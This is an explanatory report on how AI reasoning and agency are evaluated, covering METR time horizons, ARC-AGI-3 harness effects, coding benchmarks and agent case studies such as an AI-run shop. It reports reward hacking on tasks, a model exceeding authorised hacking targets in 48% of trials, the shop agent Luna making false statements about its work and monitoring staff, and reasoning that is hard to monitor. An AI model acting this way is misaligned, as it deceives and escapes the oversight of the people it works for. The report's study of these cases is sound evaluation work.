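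*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions without a list of failures "a numerator without a denominator". An assessor who wants to know whether AI can reason beyond its training data can rely on the zeta theorem. The 3% is more informative about what a particular product can do on a fixed budget, although specialists had failed for years to solve these problems.

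### Answering without written steps

Reasoning models normally write a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers can instead make the model answer immediately, often with a single token. The model then has to find the answer in one pass through its layers. Testers compared Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks, most of them in this single-token form.

| Task, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
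|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 3% | 15% |

The testers summarised the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, here 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The testers plotted success against this time, fitted an S-shaped curve that falls as tasks get longer, and took the horizon as the point where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was about 3 minutes. The next section covers time horizons for agents, which may write and act as much as they like.

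Astra broke the method. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The answer depended heavily on how the testers dealt with this:

| Data used for Astra's curve | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 single-token benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same benchmarks plus ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored at 0% | 19 minutes |
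| Only the benchmarks that Astra had not saturated | 9 minutes |

For the first row, the 95% confidence interval started at 13 minutes and had no useful upper limit. With the imaginary benchmarks, it ran from 8 minutes to an hour, and the testers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. They assumed that Astra would fail on very long tasks because it already did badly on some short ones, such as KenKen. One critic objected that the imaginary zeros largely produce the result. On the real data, Astra might well solve about half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The critic said only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, if Astra has a well-defined one.

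The critic's doubt is reasonable, because Astra's horizon on individual benchmarks ranges from about 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours for spotting sabotage in a list of an agent's actions. The horizon also depends on the required success rate, and at 80% it is only about a minute and a half with the imaginary benchmarks included. The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is good evidence of a large advance over GPT-5.5, but it cannot be used to predict whether Astra will solve a particular 20-minute problem without writing.

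These tests are hard to classify as either pattern recognition or reasoning. An immediate answer looks like recognition, as when a radiologist sees a tumour at a glance. But a chain of ten look-ups has intermediate steps, since each look-up starts from the previous result. Astra seems to carry out these steps inside the network, where nobody can read them.

In an experiment that supports this, the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem and still allowed no written reasoning. Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 points. The numbers contain no hint about the solution, so they probably help by letting the network do more computation before it answers.

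Assessors should assign a test to the reasoning tier based on what the task requires, whether or not the system writes out its reasoning. They should be cautious about treating a chain of thought as a full account of how a system reached its answer. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra needs fewer written steps. Doctors who want to check the reasons a system gives for a diagnosis should compare them with the patient's records, because a convincing explanation may leave out the step that went wrong.

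### Checkable and open-ended problems

Nearly all the tests so far have answers that a computer can mark. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on such problems and how it performs on open-ended ones. One plausible reason is that developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run some code. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because people may disagree about whether the choice was good and may not know for years.

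The main evidence Kapoor and colleagues cite is a study they helped to write, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers graded one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

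The agents did all the programming without help but showed poor judgement. They began with ideas much like those of the human researchers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the money unspent.

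Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The models were also older than Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is useful support because it comes from a different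 group and different kinds of task.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. These results are impressive, but people can check a derivation and test whether a device works. A closer counterexample comes from Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who had Fable 5.2 carry out original academic research. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the result as interesting and useful. One favourable opinion of one project is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rejections of Opus 4.8's papers may already be out of date.

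The zeta theorem also shows that solving a checkable problem can require some of the judgement that open-ended work needs. Lean could check the finished proof, but not show which methods to combine or when to give up on an approach. Unlike a model working on a proof, however, the agents writing research papers had no reliable way to check whether they had succeeded.

On balance, the gap is real for the systems tested so far. The claim that it is growing has less support, and showing growth would require repeated measurements of open-ended work over time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

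Many practical problems include both questions with a checkable answer and questions of judgment. A biopsy can show whether a lung lesion is a tumour, but no test can settle whether it was sensible, given what the doctors knew, to wait two months for a second scan. To assess an AI system's judgment, a hospital could collect plans for the same new patients from the system and from its own doctors, then ask several outside specialists to grade them without knowing who wrote each one.

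## Testing agency

To test agency, evaluators give a system a goal and some tools, let it act until it stops, and then check the result. The hospital could test its follow-up agent on a copy of its booking system filled with fifty invented patients, including some with old addresses and some who miss their first appointment. The score would be the number of patients who get the right scan at the right time, regardless of what the agent reports in its closing message.

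A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were, so METR, the nonprofit that asked models to design new evaluations, reports time horizons. These are like the time horizon in the previous section, but they measure agents, which can write and act at length before they finish.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which runs as follows:

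1. Collect tasks. The set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program can mark each one as passed or failed.

2. Time skilled people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, somebody estimates its length.

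3. Run the agent. Testers try out harnesses on a small practice set and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. The agent then makes six to eight separate attempts at each task in the main set.

4. Check for cheating. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing mark without really doing the task, and correct the scores.

5. Fit a curve of the success rate against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty. Each task counts for less if the set contains many others like it.

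6. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the two horizons that METR publishes.

7. Repeat the fit many times on random selections of the tasks and attempts. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

METR paid people extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

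A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and somebody who already knew the project would finish sooner. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours.

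A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

### From a horizon to a success rate

The curve in step 5 is a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks toward zero for very long ones. With METR's formula slightly rearranged, the probability of success is:

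P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Other figures there imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Setting h to 12 hours, p to 0.8 and t to 70 minutes gives a β of about 0.59.

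The slope is easier to understand in terms of odds, the number of successes for each failure. At 12 hours the odds are one to one. They grow by a factor of about 1.5 each time the task length halves, which is a slope of 0.41 per doubling in logarithms. A success rate of 80% is odds of four to one, reached after between three and four halvings, at 70 minutes. A rate of 95% is odds of 19 to one, reached after about seven halvings, at roughly 5 minutes.

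| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese news article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, gives GPT-6 the same two horizons, 12 hours and 70 minutes. This is probably a mix-up, since both figures match METR's for Claude Opus 4.6.

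The table shows why a headline horizon of 12 hours can mislead a buyer. If the hospital needs an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the relevant horizon is 5 minutes. However, that figure depends on the far end of the curve, where the logistic formula fits badly because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models occasionally fail.

These failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR checked this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. A more reliable agent would therefore have received a lower headline number. With horizons of 9 hours and 2 hours, the formula gives a 95% horizon of about 22 minutes instead of 5.

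METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. An assessor who needs high reliability should test for it on tasks from the job. If an agent completes 59 independent tasks without a failure, the assessor can be about 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is at least 95%.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the agent is unreliable on every task of that length or reliably good at some and bad at others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon. GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% if every task were a coin toss.

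### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for five models. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
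| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 hours to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test it. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so the data provide little evidence of where the upper part of the curve should go. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

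A new set of much longer tasks followed in November, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. The figure of a working week is best read as rough, since the interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

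Time Horizon 1.1, the January revision, shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, in many cases because the descriptions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of an old version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Lower results for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

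The times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 16 hours could take 4. Such errors probably inflate the highest horizons, because the longest estimates are often too long. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

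Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human times, so a task that most people failed can look short if one person solved it quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore fairly robust to how analysts treat the human times, but Time Horizon 1.1 shows it is more sensitive to the choice of tasks.

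A handful of tasks can greatly change a single model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems in which the agent has to make a program run better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of machine-learning work.

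Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January revision, noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at the 50% horizon but close to it at 80%. The two horizons had previously risen together, so part of the jump at 50% may be noise. The 80% horizon is also uncertain, since fitting other reasonable curves could double it, so an assessor should quote both.

Even if time horizons were measured accurately, equal ratios between them would not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but difficulty rose again above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore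 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also casts doubt on the 95% horizon of Opus 4.6, because both 5 minutes and 22 minutes fall in the range where task length hardly predicts success.

METR's time horizons are good evidence that one generation of agents can handle much longer software tasks than the last, but they don't reliably show small differences between two current models, whose confidence intervals usually overlap. METR has also found quite different horizons in other domains, which a later section covers.

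### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can find out what its goal is, a part of agency that METR's tasks leave out because METR gives its agents the goal at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent enters an unfamiliar environment, similar to a simple computer game, without any instructions. For example, one key might move a blue square, another might change its colour, and a gate might open only when the colour matches a mark in the corner. The agent has to discover all this by trying things, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

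ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Huxiu, ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even once it could solve the levels. Its records showed that Astra turned the rules of each game into logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the position.

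Astra's two overall scores come from different harnesses. According to AGI Society, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. An agent's harness usually sends the model a new request for each action. If the harness passes on only the past moves and the resulting screens, the model may have to work out the rules of the game again before every move. Losing the earlier reasoning is especially serious in ARC-AGI-3 because the games come with no instructions.

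There is a good case for each number. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, since no developer chooses the settings. OpenAI published Astra's 99.9% in a table beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but its note about the special harness mentions only Astra. If Opus 5 ran in the standard harness, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. But the standard harness discards a model's working, which puts a model that depends on it at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to match real use better and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3.

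An assessment should use the score from the harness that the system will actually have. A hospital that buys an agent built on OpenAI's own interface, with reasoning preserved, should use 99.9%. A hospital whose software company connects several developers' models through a common interface should use 62.7%, or ask the company to preserve the reasoning. An assessor checking safety thresholds should use the higher score, because underestimating a system is the dangerous error and a determined user could build the better harness. An assessor with no particular use in mind should report both scores and name the harnesses, rather than average the scores, because the average would not describe a system that anyone runs.

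Harnesses matter less in some tests. When METR moved its tasks to new testing software, it ran five models in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but these changes were small compared with the confidence intervals. Switching software may have had less effect because METR's tasks state the goal and much of an agent's progress stays in the files it has written.

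Longer jobs bring back the memory problem because an agent's work can outgrow its context window. Many harnesses then replace the older part with a summary, and OpenAI notes that each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's Codex harness can now let Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, though this option was still experimental in September 2026. A hospital testing an agent that follows patients for months should ask which method the harness uses and include test cases that depend on information from weeks earlier.

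### Three benchmarks of practical work

OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and FrontierCode 2.0 are closer to ordinary work than ARC-AGI-3, but a percentage means something different in each.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What the score reflects | Best score in developers' comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | Operates ordinary computer software | How much of each task the agent completed | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
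| Agents' Last Exam | Does professional tasks from across the economy | Overall performance in all the fields | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of existing software projects | Whether a project's maintainer would accept the change | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. An agent that completed 70% of every task would score 70% under such a rule, but zero if only finished tasks counted. A hospital would consider it a failure if an agent booked a patient's scan but didn't send the letter telling them about it. Buyers should therefore ask how often the agent finished the whole task.

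The exact version of the test also matters. Astra's 72.6% is for the offline set, the subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent handles changing websites. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same set under the official settings. OpenAI warns that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for some of its own published results, so those scores are not comparable.

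OpenAI also reports how long the agents worked, which METR's horizons do not measure. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%, took roughly 75 minutes. Speed matters because a slow agent may be useless for a task such as finding a bed for a patient tonight.

Agents' Last Exam covers many more kinds of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise it for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that a benchmark for the most advanced models should concentrate on fields where those models will have the most impact, such as chip design and biology. They have an interest in this argument because their own benchmark, GDPx, concentrates its 206 tasks on such fields.

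Broad coverage suits a government that wants to know how much of the economy AI could affect, while GDPx's approach suits someone tracking the most advanced models. Neither overall score is much use to a buyer such as a hospital, which should ask for the score in its own field. On GDPx, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, has the scoring rule closest to real use because it reflects the standards of a software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and look at more than whether the code runs. Even the best agent in the comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, scored only 49.1%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

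OpenAI's results on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, show that instructions in the harness can matter here too. OpenAI ran Astra with a message that told it to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, about the same as Claude Fable 5 (53.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (53.4%). Codex includes a similar message, so its users also benefit, but someone who uses Astra without one may get worse code than the score suggests.

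The tasks and models in the table vary along with the scoring, so the falling scores do not prove that stricter scoring is responsible. Scoring the same work in two ways gives better evidence.

### What automatic scoring misses

In 2025, METR compared automatic tests of agents' code with human review. Agents often wrote code that passed the tests but that a project could not use as it was, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, reports that maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of poor code quality or because the changes ignored the project's conventions.

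An automated test runs the program and compares its output with the expected output. It does not show whether the next programmer will understand the code, whether the agent duplicated an existing function, or whether the agent explained its changes. People care about these things because they have to maintain the software for years, and code accepted only because it works will be harder to change later.

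The same thing can happen in the hospital's test with invented patients. A program that checks whether every patient has a scan on the right date would miss a letter that frightens the patient, or a note so vague that the next doctor has to start again. The hospital could have a nurse take over each finished case and record how many minutes it takes to correct the work. This measure is more useful than a pass mark, because an agent whose work always needs two minutes of correction may save a lot of time, while one whose work needs an hour may save none.

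Automatic scoring can also overlook harm done on the way to a correct result, and some tests now measure that harm separately. OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Going beyond permission is a propensity, not a capability, but it belongs in a test of agency because an agent that can act can also exceed its instructions. In the hospital's test, the agent should have access to some records it has no reason to open, so testers can see whether it opens them.

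Well-specified tasks cannot test whether an agent asks for information it needs. In an OpenAI demonstration that Huxiu describes, someone changing careers wanted a website to help them find a job. The previous model worked for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. A test that rewards only working without help would count that question against Astra, although the answer could change the whole site. Testers can leave an important fact out of some tasks and have a person available to supply it. An agent should ask only in those tasks.

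Results on real work are much less impressive than a week-long horizon suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch's work is mostly research and analysis, so the finding may not apply to simpler office jobs.

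In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from Naam's choice of comparison, since the longer horizons were converted from a general capability score, not measured directly on agents. METR also cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than most real jobs. Still, Naam's result is consistent with METR's comparison of the two ways of scoring and with Hong's tests. A buyer should not expect an agent with a week-long horizon to do a week of an employee's work unsupervised, and should keep the first real assignments to a few hours or less, with somebody checking each one.

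## Learning from case studies of agents at work

A case study follows an agent in a real job, sometimes for months, whereas a benchmark usually ends within hours or days. Unlike in a benchmark, the agent's mistakes cost real money, and people behave in ways no test designer planned. Case studies can therefore reveal problems that benchmarks miss, such as customers who enjoy talking an agent into bad deals.

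A case study can't show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, so a single success rules out very little, and even less if the operator wouldn't have reported a failure. A single case is more useful for disproving a claim. If a vendor says that its follow-up agent never forgets a patient, one forgotten patient disproves the claim, and the details of the case suggest what to test next.

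Four questions help in reading any case:

1. What was the agent allowed to do? An agent that can only suggest orders cannot waste much money, so a clean record is weak evidence of good judgement.
2. How often did people step in, and what did they do? "Autonomous" may mean that nobody helped, or that staff fixed the agent's mistakes every morning. Help before the start counts too.
3. What is the comparison? A loss is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would have done with the same budget in the same place.
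4. Who chose to publish the case? Developers have reasons to publish successes, and newspapers like funny failures.

Famous cases are a small and unusual sample. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws instead on interviews with organisations in various regions and sectors, although interviewees also choose what to mention.

### Shops run by an agent

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that studies how agents behave in the real world, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment, but Claude had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent's tools included web search, a place to keep notes, and a way to talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system.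 Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers.

According to The Decoder, the agent lost money over the month because it sold products below cost and gave too many discounts. Anthropic recounts that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Few ordinary customers would put so much effort into fooling a shopkeeper, so the office was an unusually hard test of resistance to manipulation.

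For a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added another agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable, though The Decoder calls the results of the new hierarchy mixed. Because Anthropic changed the model and the organisation together, we can't tell from the profit which change helped.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs had moved on to full-sized shops and cafes within about a year of the first vending machine. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Its agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*.

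Luna had far more freedom than the office shopkeeper. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how it also chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers, while the human employees greeted customers and filled the shelves.

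Several news outlets reported errors in the first weeks:

- Luna made mistakes in staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It bought too many toilet seat covers and kept ordering candles.
- It opened the shop without window displays.
- It paid female employees less, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). A pay gap in one small shop can have several causes.
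- It made false statements about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. These reports come from OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident summary written by AI, so they need more checking than the others.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Huxiu. At that rate, $100,000 would last about six and a half months. Huxiu blames Luna's poor judgement, such as falling behind on the rent and approving requests for leave without checking them. Late rent is a strange explanation for a loss, because the shop owes the same amount whenever it pays, apart from any penalties. It may show that Luna lost track of a date or was short of cash. Careless approval of leave could cost money if it left the shop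 without staff.

It is hard to tell how much people helped Luna, the shop's AI agent. The founders were "free to sit back and observe", according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Luna told Sherwood News that advisers at Andon Labs "help with certain things". An agent's own account is poor evidence of how much help it had, especially if the agent has made false statements about its work. A log of every intervention would show how much people did.

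The case also lacks a comparison, because nobody gave a human manager the same budget for a similar shop nearby, and new shops often lose money in their first months. Publicity makes the result even harder to interpret, because it can raise sales by bringing in curious customers, and the oddest mistakes get the most coverage. The founders say they want to learn how AI models behave in situations that will become common, but SFist suggests that media attention may have been the main aim.

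The ordering mistakes are better evidence than the loss, because they recurred elsewhere. At a cafe that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Anyone in the kitchen would have noticed the missing stove, so an assessor could test whether an agent asks about the premises before buying supplies.

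### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, in 11 days. The Lean proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover a proof, but they had to supply every step that a human reader would take for granted.

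Their early attempts failed. The agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, according to Anthropic. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The work went roughly as follows:

1. An agent wrote a statement and posted it on the platform.
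2. Other agents usually checked whether the statement was true as written.
3. An agent proved the statement, or split it into smaller ones and proved that it followed from them.
4. Lean checked that proof, taking the smaller statements for granted until somebody proved them.
5. Once all the smaller statements had proofs, the platform marked the larger one as proved.

Agents could ask the platform which statements were ready to work on, so none had to remember the whole project. Their reviews also saved effort. On the last day, for example, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one), and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but agents might have wasted hours looking for one.

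Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a platform that checked each proof separately, so its "proved" mark was not final. When a team member asked whether the whole theorem was done, an agent replied that it was still "pending the independent re-check". The team then rebuilt all the proofs outside the platform as a single project. One tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and an independently written checker accepted every part.

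A second checker is useful because Lean itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used one such fault to produce a fake proof of the same theorem. Two ways of running the same code in Lean gave different answers, and anything can be proved from a contradiction like this. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

During the run, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A human reviewer also commented on which of two known arguments the agents had used. The most important human contribution came earlier, when the team saw why the first attempts had failed and supplied a platform that Peng's group had built. Calling the run "largely autonomous" is accurate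 but leaves out that earlier work.

Anthropic repeated the work with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the agents. One agent led 999 helpers, who shared a database and a code archive. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text as in the earlier run and produced a proof a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier run. Much of the planning was already done, so the shorter time cannot be credited to the new model alone.

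The obvious human comparison is a project at Imperial College London, led by Kevin Buzzard and funded from 2024 to 2029. Comparing 11 days with five years would be unfair, because the project's current phase aims to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, and its members write code for other mathematicians to read and reuse. Buzzard called Claude's proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it.

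Anthropic chose to publish this success, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts from its own reasoning, so the excerpts are a poor guide to how the agents usually behaved. Readers don't have to trust Anthropic nearly as much about the proof, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can download it and run the check.

### Code at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt reported these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

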